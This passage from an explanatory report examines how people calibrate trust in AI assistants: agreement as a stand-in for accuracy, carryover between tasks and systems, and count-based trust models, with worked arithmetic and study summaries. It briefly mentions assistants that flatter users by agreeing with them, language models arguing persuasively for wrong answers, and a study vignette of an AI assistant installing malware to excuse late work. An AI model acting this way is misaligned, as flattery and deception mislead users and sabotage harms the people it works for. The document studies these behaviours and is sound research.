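Most of the experiments described so far showed people the correct answer after each trial. Ordinary users often don't see it. Some answers can't be checked at all. A woman who asks a chatbot why her great-grandfather left his village in 1921 may get a plausible story about failed harvests that nobody alive can confirm. In other cases, users get feedback late or only some of the time, as with selective feedback. Someone who takes a chatbot's advice on a pension will find out in thirty years how the investments did, and even then won't know how much was due to the advice and how much to the markets. Other answers can be checked, but doing so takes time. A manager could check a summary of a 60-page contract by reading the contract, but that would take the two hours the summary was meant to save.

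Jones and colleagues suspect that prompt, clear confirmation is the exception, because people mostly consult language models about things they don't already know.

### Agreement as a stand-in for the truth

Users who can't see whether an answer was right look for other signs of quality, such as whether it is absurd, contradicts an earlier answer or sounds hesitant. Jones and colleagues describe an experiment from 2000 in which people learned how good their advisers were at dating historical events without seeing the right dates. The participants may have known enough to see that 1450, for example, was a poor guess for the date of the US Constitution.

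Users who cannot see whether an answer was right mainly judge it against their own opinion. They can treat an assistant as probably right when it agrees with them and probably wrong when it doesn't, and give more weight to the cases where they felt sure. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) call this the agreement-in-confidence heuristic in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*.

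Suppose a user is right on 80% of two-choice questions and knows it. They think an assistant is right on 90%, with nine imagined successes and one imagined failure behind that belief, and the two make their errors independently. The assistant then disagrees with them. Exactly one of them must be right, so there are two possibilities:

user right, assistant wrong: 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08

user wrong, assistant right: 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18

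The chance that the assistant was wrong is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 31%, so the user should conclude that the mistake was probably their own. The disagreement counts as 0.31 of a failure and 0.69 of a success, which lowers their belief by 1.9 points to (9 + 0.69)/11, or 88.1%. An error they were certain of would have lowered it by 8.2 points.

In general, if the user's chance of being right is *c* and their belief in the assistant is *m*, then after a disagreement

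chance the assistant was wrong = c(1 − m) / [c(1 − m) + (1 − c)m]

| Chance the user is right | Chance the assistant was wrong | Belief after the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 90.0% |
| 80% | 31% | 88.1% |
| 95% | 68% | 84.7% |
| 100% | 100% | 81.8% |

Pescetelli and Yeung give the example of someone who is 80% sure of an answer and therefore gives an adviser who disagrees a 20% chance of being right. That is correct only if the person previously thought the adviser was as likely to be wrong as right. Someone who had expected the adviser to be right 90% of the time and reasoned this way would lower that estimate to 83.6%, a drop more than three times as large as it should be.

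The inference also goes wrong if the user is overconfident. Suppose they are right 80% of the time but feel 95% sure. They will then treat each disagreement as stronger evidence against the assistant than it is, and seeing more answers won't correct the mistake. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, the two will agree on 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 74%, of the questions. A user who knew their own accuracy could correctly infer the assistant's 90% accuracy from this. One who thought they were right 95% of the time would estimate 77%. One who treated their own answers as the truth would estimate 74%, and would wrongly conclude that the assistant was less accurate than they were.

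Shared errors cause the opposite problem. Suppose a second assistant is right only 80% of the time and makes exactly the same mistakes as the user. Because the two always agree, the user's estimate of the assistant's accuracy climbs towards 100%. The user will prefer this assistant to the one that is right 90% of the time, although it can never correct them. Users who knew their own accuracy would have reason to be suspicious, because even a perfect assistant would agree with them on only 80% of the questions. Agreement would be just as uninformative from an assistant that goes along with whatever the user says. Jones and colleagues list agreeableness among the features of language models that could lead people to trust them too much.

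### Preferring advisers who agree

Pescetelli and Yeung tested the heuristic with advisers that existed only as photographs and recorded voices. Participants saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second, then said which box had more and how sure they were. They then heard an adviser's opinion and gave a final answer. The researchers adjusted the difficulty so that people were right about 71% of the time on their own. Half of the participants heard a tone whenever their final answer was wrong, and the others got no feedback on individual answers.

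In the first experiment, with 46 participants, the advisers were right 60% or 80% of the time, and their errors were independent of the participants'. The more accurate advisers had more influence on participants' answers, even without the tone. As expected from the arithmetic, agreement is a usable guide to accuracy under these conditions.

The second experiment, also with 46 people, separated agreement from accuracy. One adviser was right 80% of the time but agreed with the participant on only 60% of trials, while another was right 60% of the time and agreed on 80%. People who heard the tone gave higher trust ratings to accurate advisers and, to a lesser extent, to agreeable ones. Without the tone, ratings followed agreement, and accuracy made no detectable difference. The agreeable, inaccurate adviser sided with participants slightly more often when they were wrong (83%) than when they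 were right (79%), so its agreement should have made them slightly less confident. Accurate advisers still influenced people's answers slightly more without the tone, so people may have picked up something that their ratings didn't reflect.

A third experiment compared three advisers who were equally accurate and agreed with people equally often, but at different times. Without the tone, people put more trust in the adviser who tended to agree when they felt sure than in the one whose agreement was unrelated to how sure they felt. With the tone, they most trusted the adviser who tended to agree when they were unsure, which is when support is most useful. This fits the idea that people weight agreement by confidence, but the groups had only 23 and 25 people. Without the tone, trust should have differed most between the two advisers with opposite patterns, but that difference was not significant.

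People treat machine advice in a similar way. In *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, Lu and Yin (2021) asked 301 people to predict whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again. Participants made a prediction, saw a model's prediction and then gave a final answer, but never learned what the person had actually decided. The first 20 cases were ones on which people usually feel sure. The model was right on 70% of these cases in every group, but it matched the usual human answer on 40%, 70% or 100% of them, depending on the group.

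Everyone then saw the same model predictions on ten harder cases. When the model disagreed with their first answer, people who had seen it match the usual human answer every time switched more often than those who had seen it match only 40% of the time. The difference was about half a standard deviation. People also thought the model that always matched was more accurate. On six of the first 20 cases, most people are confident but wrong, and that model made all six mistakes. The experiment combined overconfidence with shared errors, and people's trust was wrong in the direction the arithmetic predicts.

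In another experiment with 402 people, Lu and Yin varied how sure people felt when they agreed with the model and when they disagreed. Confident disagreements lowered people's reliance on the model only if they had also felt sure when they agreed with it. To make this comparison, Lu and Yin had to drop the quarter of participants who had agreed with the model most often, which weakens the protection that random assignment gives.

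Trust can also change when the AI agrees with a person at a constant rate. In one experiment, 34 people judged whether each of 560 faces was real or AI-generated, then saw a simulated AI's verdict but not the right answer. The AI agreed with each person on 75% of the faces, whatever they had said, and people rated its reliability at regular intervals. Many people's ratings barely changed, but some rose or fell markedly. Steady ratings were sensible, because participants were right only about half the time and, as the first row of the table shows, someone who is guessing learns nothing about the AI from a disagreement.

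People's brains responded distinctly when the AI disagreed with them. But changes in their ratings of its reliability correlated with brain activity just before they gave their own judgement by pressing a key, when they hadn't yet seen the AI's verdict. How people reach their own answer may therefore affect how they rate an AI. The evidence is indirect because people rated the AI once per block of trials, so their ratings can't be matched to single disagreements.

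### Showing people the outcome

Telling people how accurate a model has been overall may be enough to stop them from judging it by how often it agrees with them. Lu and Yin repeated their experiment with 466 new participants and told them, after the first 20 cases, that the model had been right on either 50% or 80% of those cases. Participants then relied more on the more accurate model, and the researchers found no overall effect of how often it had agreed with participants. When the model was right 80% of the time, participants relied on it slightly less if it had often agreed with them, but this difference could be due to chance.

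Such a reversal would make sense. On two-choice questions, someone who agreed with an 80% accurate model only half the time was right on at most 70% of the questions, so they have good reason to defer to it. Someone who agreed with it on 80% of the questions was right on at least 60% and possibly all of them.

Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2021), in *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?*, compared showing people outcomes with explaining how an AI had reached its predictions. In two experiments, with 800 and 711 people, participants estimated the chance that a couple who had met through speed dating would want a second date, then revised the estimate after seeing the AI's. The researchers measured how far people moved towards the AI:

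weight of advice = (first estimate − final estimate) / (first estimate − AI's estimate)

Someone who raises their estimate from 40% to 50% after seeing the AI's estimate of 80% has a weight of advice of 0.25, because they moved a quarter of the way toward the AI's estimate. Some participants also saw bar charts showing which factors had influenced the AI's estimates, either overall or for the couple they were judging. Some learned after each final estimate whether the couple had gone on a second date.

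Seeing outcomes raised the weight people gave the AI's advice by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. The charts' estimated effects were about half that size or less, and only one of the four comparisons was significant. Neither outcomes nor charts improved the accuracy of people's final estimates much. The AI was better than people on average, so those who saw outcomes had good reason to follow it more. A poor AI should lose influence when people see how its predictions turn out, but the experiments didn't include one.

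Outcomes are also weaker evidence about a forecast than about a plain answer. If the AI gives a couple a 60% chance of meeting again and they never do, its estimate may still have been right. Even so, Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online magazine, reports that some participants distrusted the AI after a single failure, while others changed their estimates more than it recommended. For example, someone who started at 25% might see the AI's estimate of 50% and move to 75%.

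The studies by Lu and Yin and by Pescetelli and Yeung predate ChatGPT, and their advisers gave answers without arguing for them. Jones and colleagues studied advisers that argue. In their third experiment, 203 students each had four conversations with a language model that argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. In a fifth conversation, the model argued against the correct answer that the student had been most confident about. Among students who had seen the correct answer after each conversation, 67% gave in to the model that had always been right and 21% to the one that had always been wrong. Among students who had not seen the correct answers, 38% and 48% gave in, a difference that could be due to chance. In an earlier experiment without feedback, where the final question was one people felt unsure about, both models persuaded about nine people in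 ten.

The students could not use agreement to judge the model's accuracy, because each had been wrong on half of the first four questions and the model agreed with them on half, however accurate it was. Even without feedback, people might learn more about a system's accuracy in ordinary use, where more accurate systems would usually agree with them more often.

The students could partly tell true arguments from false ones. In the first four conversations without feedback, when the model disagreed with them, its arguments persuaded them 81% of the time if they were for a true answer and 48% if they were for a false one. But students who resisted a false argument seem to have carried little of their doubt into the final conversation. Without seeing the correct answer, they couldn't be sure they had been right to resist.

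### Errors that cost no trust

An error that nobody notices does not reduce trust in a system. It may even increase trust if the user believes the answer is right.

Suppose an assistant is right 60% of the time, but its user starts out believing it is right 70% of the time, as if they had already seen seven correct answers and three errors. Over the next 40 answers, the assistant makes 16 errors. If the user notices only four of them and counts the other 12 as correct answers, their estimate will rise to 43/50, or 86%. If they had noticed every error, it would have fallen to 62%.

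Unnoticed errors can also hide an asymmetry between failures and successes. Suppose users start out believing that the AI is right 80% of the time, with a prior strength of nine. An error they notice then lowers their estimate by eight points, and an answer they take to be right raises it by two. If they notice one error in four, the average change after an error is 0.25 × (−8) + 0.75 × 2, or a fall of half a point. A researcher who knows which answers were wrong would therefore find that trust falls by half a point after an error and rises by two points after a correct answer. These users would seem forgiving because they missed most of the errors.

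An answer that looks right is weak evidence for users who know they miss most errors, because most wrong answers look right to them too. Suppose someone's starting trust is equivalent to having seen nine right answers and one wrong one, and they notice only a quarter of errors. An answer that looks right should raise their trust by 0.2 percentage points, instead of the 0.9 that would be appropriate if they noticed every error. An error they do notice should still lower it by 8.2 points. The fall is 39 times the rise, with no asymmetry beyond what sound reasoning produces. A steep drop in trust after the first obvious mistake may therefore be especially reasonable in areas where mistakes are hard to spot.

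When users can check an answer, their trust affects whether they do, so too much trust can be as hard to correct as too little. Suppose a check takes ten minutes and always finds an error, while an undetected error wastes an hour. Checking is worthwhile only if the chance of an error is above one in six. A user who thinks the assistant is right 90% of the time won't check, so they may never learn that it is right only 70% of the time.

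Wrong advice can also make people feel more certain. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that people rarely write about, and an AI model that got almost all of them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

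One of the experiments, with 812 people, also measured confidence. Without money at stake, participants who had no access to the AI were right 28% of the time and rated their confidence at 30 out of 100. Those who could ask the AI were right 10% of the time and rated their confidence at 76. On average, they asked for advice on 5.4 of the six questions, and the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 17% to 1%.

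The higher confidence may have been reasonable. Participants could not have known that the researchers had picked questions to make the AI fail, and someone who thinks chatbots are right about three-quarters of the time could sensibly report a confidence of 76. But participants knew little that would help them check the answers, so they could keep a belief formed on easier questions even when the AI got these harder ones wrong.

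Paying people ten cents for each right answer and taking ten cents for each wrong one helped a little. Those with access to the AI asked for advice on 4.9 questions instead of 5.4, and were right 17% of the time instead of 10%. Their confidence hardly changed, at 74. Marcoccia and colleagues measured people's confidence in their own final answers, which can rise because they trust the AI more or because they now have an answer to give. Asking people how likely they thought the AI's next answer was to be right would help separate these two causes.

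## Spread of trust and distrust to other tasks and systems

The people who asked an AI about film details had probably never checked it on that subject. Some may have trusted it because it had been right about other things. This would be carryover, in which trust or distrust formed on one task or system becomes the starting point for another.

Suppose Leila sees an assistant mistranslate several business letters. She may then expect less from its spreadsheet formulas, from the dictation feature in the same app, from another company's translation tool, or from AI in general. Each reaction is reasonable if the cause of the mistranslations could also cause errors in that task or system.

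| Where the belief carries over | When carryover is reasonable | When it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Another task for the same system | The model loses track of long texts, whatever it is doing with them | The model saw little text in one language, which doesn't affect its formulas |
| Another feature of the same product | Both features use the same faulty microphone or database | A different company supplies the second feature |
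| Another system of the same kind | Both companies license the same model | The errors came from one company's outdated glossary |
| AI in general | The user has met few AI systems, and most of those they will meet work in similar ways | One system is a chatbot and the other plays chess |

### How far a belief should carry over

Leila doesn't know how good her assistant is at translation or at spreadsheets. She should ask whether, among all the assistants she might have been given, those that translate well also tend to write good formulas. If that relationship is a straight line, and the translations tell her about the formulas only by showing how well the assistant translates, then

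change in belief about formulas = slope × change in belief about translation

slope = correlation × (spread of formula accuracy / spread of translation accuracy)

The spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across assistants. When it is the same for both tasks, the slope equals the correlation.

Suppose Leila expects 80% accuracy on both tasks, with a prior strength of nine for translation. One bad translation lowers her belief about translation to 72%, and a long run of them might lower it to 60%. Her belief about the formulas should then be:

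| Correlation between the two abilities | After one bad translation | After a long run of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 79% | 78% |
| 0.5 | 76% | 70% |
| 0.8 | 74% | 64% |

Leila should ignore the translations when judging the formulas only if the correlation is zero. If the correlation is weak, a single translation error should lower her belief about the formulas by less than one point, a change she might not bother to report. If it is strong, most of the drop in her belief about the translations should carry over to the formulas.

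Direct evidence should soon outweigh a carried-over belief. If Leila expects 64% of the formulas to be correct, again with a prior strength of nine, and then checks 20 and finds no errors, her estimate should rise to 89%.

### The same assistant on a new task

In the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, people used what they thought was one assistant for grammar, travel planning and questions about pictures. Those whose belief was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with it about 3 points higher, or about 4 points by a simpler calculation. The researchers treat this as irrational because they assume a rational user would completely reset their belief between unrelated tasks.

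That assumption is hard to defend, because a developer who improves a model often improves it at several tasks at once, so a good record on one task is some evidence about the others. If accuracy on two tasks had a correlation of 0.3 and equal spreads, carrying over 3 points in 10 would be exactly right. Participants also had little other information. After the researchers accounted for people's final beliefs on the previous task, average starting beliefs on the three tasks differed by less than three points, although the AI's accuracy ranged from 30% to 90%.

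A bigger worry is that some of the 3 or 4 points may not be carryover. Someone who thinks well of AI tends to end one task and start the next with a high belief, even if they learned nothing from the first. The random order of the tasks helps check this, because chance decided how accurate the AI had been on the previous task. When that accuracy was 10 points higher, people's next starting belief was 0.9 points higher. So people who had just seen the AI get 90% of picture questions right started about 5 points higher than those who had just seen it get 30% of grammar questions right.

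A rough calculation suggests that the original estimate of 3 points in 10 was about right. The effect of accuracy looks much smaller than that because beliefs about the AI changed much less than its accuracy did. If people started with a prior strength of nine and updated at half the prescribed rate, those two groups would have finished the previous task only about 16 points apart, and the 5-point gap at the start of the next task is about a third of that.

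The researchers also compared each person only with themselves and found just 0.4 points of carryover per 10, which could easily be chance. But this method tends to underestimate carryover when there are only two observations per person. Someone who starts the second task with an unusually high belief will tend to finish it high too, and then to start the third task lower than they started the second. Their final belief then rises from the first task to the second, while their starting belief falls from the second to the third, which can cancel out real carryover.

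### Confidently wrong about one kind of question

Dhuliawala and colleagues tested whether distrust carries over from one kind of question to another, using the betting game in which an AI stated its confidence in each answer. The questions were labelled as trivia or maths, and the AI gave confidently wrong answers to only one kind. Average bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind and by 0.53 cents on the other, so more than half of the effect carried over.

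Some carryover is reasonable because both kinds of question came with the same confidence figure. If it was misleading about maths, it might be misleading about trivia too. But people distinguished between the two kinds, betting an average of 5.0 cents on the affected kind and 5.4 cents on the other.

The fall in bets on the unaffected kind may not be entirely due to distrust of the AI. People had just lost money, which could make them bet less on anything. The researchers could have tested this by adding a few bets unrelated to the AI, such as on a coin toss. The labels also made it easy to tell the two kinds apart, whereas a real user may not realise that two requests draw on different abilities.

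### From one answer to another

Seeing a language model answer one question usually doesn't change how likely people think it is to answer another, randomly chosen question correctly. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its answer to a different question, and asked again. The questions came from 79 tasks, including maths, law, literature and logic puzzles. In a pilot survey, most random pairs of questions produced no change.

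This is compatible with the carryover that Biswas and colleagues found, because their participants saw ten answers before changing tasks, while the participants here saw only one. When two abilities are weakly correlated, a single answer should move a belief by less than a point, and few people report changes that small.

Vafa and colleagues trained a small language model to predict which pairs of questions would change people's beliefs, then used it to choose more such pairs for the survey, which collected 18,972 responses in all. Predictions based only on whether the first answer was right were poor. Including whether the two questions came from the same task improved them, and using the text of the questions improved them more. People therefore seem to have fairly consistent ideas about which abilities go together. For example, a wrong answer about chemistry was likely to change beliefs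 about a question on metabolism, but a right answer about a television sitcom was unlikely to change beliefs about arithmetic.

People can be wrong about which of an AI model's abilities go together. Llama-2, an open-weight model from 2023, correctly worked out how much of an income rise people would spend, but got a plain arithmetic question wrong. It also gave the correct position for one player after a series of swaps in a football match, but the wrong position for another player in an almost identical problem. In each pair, people who had seen the correct answer became more confident that the model would get the other question right.

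A more capable model can serve its users worse if they overestimate what it can do. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not the simpler single-variable kind. Users of the first model learn to give it only arithmetic, which it always gets right. Users of the second conclude that it can do any maths. If they give it equal numbers of all three kinds of problem, it will get a third of them wrong.

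The researchers looked for this effect in eight real models, the most capable of which was GPT-4. They scored how well each model's results matched the expectations they predicted people would form after seeing one answer. GPT-4 scored best of the eight for users who would rely on a model whenever they thought it more likely right than wrong, and worst for users who needed to be 99% sure. But the scores for the cautious users ranged only from 0.38 to 0.39, and the expectations didn't come from people who had used these models. Newer models may also fail in different places.

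### Other features of the same product

Products often combine several automatic features, and one may be much less reliable than the rest. Keller and Rice studied this in 2010 with a simulated flight task in which people kept a moving target in view while monitoring several gauges. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. They tested whether people would trust each aid according to its own record (component-specific trust) or trust all the aids roughly equally, as one system (system-wide trust).

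People's behaviour fitted system-wide trust better. They treated a perfectly reliable aid much as they treated an unreliable one.

An operator who merges trust in this way will check the more reliable aid too much and the less reliable one too little. Suppose one aid is always right, another is right 70% of the time, and the operator expects each to be right 85% of the time. That belief is accurate on average, so a researcher who asked only about trust in "the system" would miss both errors.

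Whether the operators were unreasonable depends on how much they had seen. At first, an error by one aid is a good reason to doubt another, since the two may share a sensor or a programmer. But a long record of correct readings from the second aid should remove most of that doubt, just as Leila's 20 correct formulas should. Operators who still treat the aids alike after seeing such a record are ignoring useful evidence, though they may have little choice, because it is hard to keep a separate tally for each gauge while busy with a second task.

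Chatbot users may find it even harder to judge each part of a system separately. A pilot can see which gauge raised an alarm, but a chatbot can pass different requests to different specialised models behind a single text box, as Dhuliawala and colleagues point out. A user who sees a bad answer from one model may then distrust another that had nothing to do with it. Showing which model produced each answer could help, provided that the models fail independently.

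### Other systems of the same kind

*One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) used a survey experiment with several algorithm-assisted tasks to study whether poor performance by one algorithm puts people off unrelated algorithms. According to Biswas and colleagues, people who had seen one algorithm do badly were less willing to use the others. Richardson and colleagues propose that a bad experience lowers people's confidence in what humans and AI can achieve together. The study covered only algorithms, so the results don't show whether a bad human adviser would put people off other advisers just as much.

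Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, found that people generalised more from one algorithm's failure to another algorithm than from one person's failure to another person. In 13 studies with a total of 3,724 people, the researchers described a failure by either an algorithm or an official doing government work, such as allocating disability benefits or looking for fraud, and then asked about a different algorithm or official.

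Longoni and colleagues think this happens because people see algorithms as more alike than humans are. Psychologists have long known that people see more variety in groups they belong to than in other groups. When 300 people rated how far various agents belonged to their own group, algorithms averaged 1.9 out of 7 and human officials 5.3. Another of the researchers' studies tested the explanation by drawing attention to the differences within each group.

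The researchers doubt that government algorithms are so alike, because agencies build some themselves and buy others from various companies. Even so, people may have good reason to generalise more from algorithms than from officials, because two agencies can run copies of the same program, which will make the same mistakes, while any two officials are different people.

Michigan's automated system wrongly accused tens of thousands of residents of fraud. Suppose someone in another state hears about this and lowers their estimate of the Michigan system's accuracy by 20 points. If they think there is a 20% chance that their own state uses the same software, and that any other software would be unrelated, they should lower their estimate for their own state's system by 4 points. This reason to generalise doesn't apply to two human officials, who are separate people, although they can share training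 and rules. To show that people generalise too much from algorithms, a study would have to tell participants whether the two systems came from the same supplier, or at least ask how likely they thought that was.

### AI in general

Experiments in *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) compared how far a bad act by one AI affects judgements of similar AIs and of AI in general. Participants read about an office assistant that installed either ordinary software or malware, the latter to have an excuse for late work. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant and a wider group were to act immorally. In the first experiment, with about 720 people, the assistant was an unnamed chatbot or human, and the group was chatbot assistants or human assistants. In the second, with 684 people, the assistant was called Ezal, and the group was all AIs or all humans.

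| Assistant and wider group | Rise for the assistant | Rise for the group | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, chatbot assistants | 1.90 | 1.19 | 63% |
| Human, human assistants | 2.63 | 0.82 | 31% |
| AI called Ezal, all AIs | 2.79 | 1.10 | 39% |
| Human called Ezal, all humans | 2.88 | 0.10 | 3% |

(The paper says that the chatbot's rating rose more than the human assistant's, but the averages it reports show the opposite.)

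Manoli and colleagues found no significant difference between chatbot assistants and human assistants in how much the group's rating rose, though it was close (p = 0.07). They did find a clear difference between all AIs and all humans, which they call a double standard because people judge all AIs, but not all humans, for the actions of one.

Even if this is a double standard, it may be fair. Adults have met thousands of people and already know that some sabotage their employers, so one more case should hardly affect their view of humanity. Their beliefs about AI rest on much less experience. In the counting model, this means the prior strength is far higher for humans. The second experiment named the assistant, widened the group and asked everyone about both AIs and humans, so it can't show which of these changes stopped the effect from spreading to humans.

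These are also moral judgements of an invented character, and they may not follow the same pattern as beliefs about accuracy. Someone who reads that an AI deliberately installed malware might worry more that AI systems will deliberately cause harm, but still expect them to translate letters correctly.

### Whether distrust spreads further than trust

Distrust can spread further than trust simply because an error changes the original belief more than a success does. Suppose a user expects 80% accuracy from two systems, with a prior strength of nine for the first, and the slope between them is 0.5, so half of any change in belief about the first carries over to the second. An error by the first system should lower belief in the first by 8 points and in the second by 4. A success should raise them by 2 points and 1 point. The error moves belief in the second system four times as far, even though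 the same share carries over. Distrust would transfer more readily than trust only if a larger share of the change carried over after errors than after successes.

Few experiments can compare how trust and distrust spread, because the comparison requires both successes and failures. Longoni and colleagues studied only failures, and Manoli and colleagues compared a harmful act with a neutral one. Vafa and colleagues' model predicted a 46% chance that a wrong answer would change someone's belief about another question, compared with 32% for a right answer. Both figures are probably too high for ordinary pairs of questions, because the researchers trained the model mostly on pairs chosen to change people's minds. The figures also measure how often beliefs changed, not by how much, and don't account for how surprising each answer was.

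The spread of trust and distrust also depends on how difficult the questions are. When a model correctly answered a basic question about colours, people were unlikely to change their beliefs about how it would do on a complex chemistry question, but a wrong answer was more likely to change them. This fits the ability model, in which failures are most informative on easy questions and successes are most informative on hard ones. An experiment that always moved from easy questions to hard ones could therefore find that distrust spreads further than trust, while one that moved from hard to easy could find that trust spreads further.

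*Learning to distrust*, by Annabelle Roberts, Emma Levine and Jane Risen, reports 21 studies of trust between people, with almost 12,000 participants (described in Nordqvist, 2026, *Consumer distrust grows twice as fast as trust, study finds*). In ten of the studies, people played online games in which they decided whether to trust a partner with money. In the other eleven, they read about everyday situations, such as lending something to a neighbour. People were less willing to trust someone else in a similar situation after one person had betrayed their trust, and more willing after one person had honoured it. The decrease was about twice as large as the increase.

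Bayes' rule prescribes a ratio of two to one for someone who expects about two-thirds of strangers to be trustworthy. The researchers would need to know what their participants expected before concluding that betrayals had too much influence. Roberts describes the participants as updating their beliefs about a whole population, but the studies also found that people lost trust partly because they felt bad after a betrayal and wanted to avoid feeling that way again. Someone could therefore refuse to trust the next person without thinking them any less honest than before.

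The effect disappeared when the partners were algorithms. Even an algorithm that kept all of a player's money did not reduce that player's trust in later games. Roberts explains that people don't see these interactions as social and so don't group AI agents together. This appears to contradict Longoni and colleagues, who found that people group algorithms together more than they group humans.

The studies may have measured different things. Players might reasonably assume that each algorithm in a game follows its own fixed instructions, and so not judge the next algorithm by one that kept their money. A benefits system's mistakes, however, could come from faults that similar systems share. This difference doesn't explain why the malicious act in the Manoli experiments affected ratings of all AIs, but those participants were rating characters in a story and had no money at stake.

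A matching test with AI would randomly assign people to see one system mostly succeed, mostly fail, or do neither. Before and after, it would measure their beliefs about that system and a second one, and pay them for accurate estimates. As in the test for excess asymmetry, everyone would start by thinking each system had a 50% chance of being right, and the questions would be equally difficult. A version with human advisers would use the same answers, and all participants would say how similar they thought the two systems or advisers were.

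Showing one answer from the first system would not be enough. With a prior strength of nine, one answer should move belief in that system by 5 points. If 40% of the change carried over to the second system after a success and 60% after a failure, belief there would rise by 2 points or fall by 3. Detecting that one-point difference in size would take nearly 1,600 people per group if individual changes had a standard deviation of 10 points. Showing ten answers, eight right for one group and eight wrong for the other, should move belief in the first system by about 16 points, so about 160 people per group would be enough.

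## Models that count successes and failures

The counting model has so far served as a standard for how a rational user should update, but researchers also use a version of it to predict what people actually do. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) uses such counts to score reputations in online commerce. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (Guo and Yang, 2020) applies the same idea to one person's trust in a machine, but lets failures count for more than successes.

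### Separate weights for success and failure

In their model, a user's trust rating lies between 0 and 1 and follows a Beta distribution with two parameters, α and β:

expected trust = α/(α + β)

A success adds a weight ws to α, and a failure adds a weight wf to β. If both weights are 1, this is the benchmark again. Suppose a user starts with α = 6 and β = 4, and that ws = 1 and wf = 3:

| Outcome | α | β | Expected trust | Change |
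|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 6 | 4 | 0.600 | |
| Success | 7 | 4 | 0.636 | +0.036 |
| Success | 8 | 4 | 0.667 | +0.030 |
| Failure | 8 | 7 | 0.533 | −0.133 |
| Success | 9 | 7 | 0.563 | +0.029 |
| Success | 10 | 7 | 0.588 | +0.026 |

After the failure, the user needs six successes to get back to 0.667. With equal weights, two would have been enough.

Guo and Yang chose this form because it reproduces three findings from earlier experiments. One is that trust depends on its previous level, because each outcome adds to the counts already there. Another is that changes shrink with experience, because the same weight makes less difference to a larger total. If our user sees 90 successes and 10 failures, one more failure will lower their trust by 1.7 points out of 100. A failure at the very start would have lowered it by 13.8 points.

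Failures also usually change trust more than successes do, though in the model this depends on both the weights and the current level of trust. With the starting total of ten and the weights above, a failure changes trust more than a success does whenever trust is above about 28%. With equal weights, as in the benchmark, the threshold is 50%.

In these models, for a given total of successes and failures, a failure lowers trust in proportion to its current level. *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) found a similar pattern using a different kind of model, fitted to data from people working with a robot that cleared a table. The more people trusted the robot, the more trust they lost when it failed and the less they gained when it succeeded.

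### Trust that settles below accuracy

If a system is right with probability *p*, then after a large number *n* of answers the user has seen about *pn* successes and (1 − *p*)*n* failures. With starting values α₀ and β₀, expected trust is roughly

(α₀ + pn × ws) / (α₀ + β₀ + pn × ws + (1 − p)n × wf)

As *n* grows, the starting values matter less and less, and trust approaches

long-run trust = p × ws / (p × ws + (1 − p) × wf)

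With equal weights, long-run trust equals *p*, the system's success rate. If the system is right 90% of the time and failures weigh three times as much as successes, long-run trust is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 0.75. A user with these weights would undertrust the system by 15 percentage points however long they used it. For long-run trust to reach 90% with the same weights, the system would have to be right about 96% of the time.

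| Accuracy | Long-run trust, equal weights | wf twice ws | wf three times ws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| 70% | 70% | 54% | 44% |
| 90% | 90% | 82% | 75% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 97% |

The claim that people weight successes and failures unequally is much stronger than the claim that they react sharply to errors. It implies that their estimate of the AI's reliability never settles on the correct value, whereas under the benchmark it still does.

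The formula can also be used in reverse, to calculate the ratio of the weights from the level at which trust settles. In the picture-recognition experiment by Yang and colleagues, final trust averaged 57, 74 and 82 out of 100 for aids that were right 70%, 80% and 90% of the time. If those were long-run levels, a failure weighed 1.8, 1.4 and 2.0 times as much as a success, well below the ratio of about three between the average fall and the average rise in trust. But 40 trials may be too few for trust to settle. The calculation also assumes that people who rate their trust at 82 believe the aid is right 82% of the time, which may not be true.

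### Fitting the model to one person

The model has four unknowns for each person, two starting values and two weights. Any guess at these numbers, combined with the record of successes and failures, gives α and β after every trial. The Beta distribution with those values gives the likelihood of the person's actual rating after that trial. Multiplying the likelihoods from all the trials gives a score for the guess.

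A handful of ratings isn't enough to estimate the model's four parameters reliably, so Guo and Yang also use data from earlier users. They fit the model to those users, find which parameter values are common, and favour estimates close to them. The estimates for a new user therefore start near typical values and become more specific to that user with each rating.

The researchers tested this on 39 people, who each completed 100 trials of steering four simulated drones while checking images for threats with the drones' help. They treated one person at a time as new and learned the common values from the other 38. They then used the new person's first ten trust ratings and every tenth one after that to predict the rest. The average error was 0.072, or about 7 points out of 100, compared with 10 points for Lee and Moray's time-series model and 14 for OPTIMo, which treats trust as a hidden state.

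However, Guo and Yang did not give either competing model all the information it normally uses. To compare all three models on the same basis, they supplied only the record of successes and failures, whereas OPTIMo normally also learns from what users do, such as when they step in. They also left out a much simpler model that repeats the person's last rating until a new one arrives. Such a model might do quite well, since trust rarely changes much in ten trials.

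Recent ratings reduced the error more than a long introduction did. The error was 5.9 points with a new rating every second trial and 8.5 points with one every 25 trials. Lengthening the introduction from five ratings to 40 reduced the error only from 7.6 points to 6.8.

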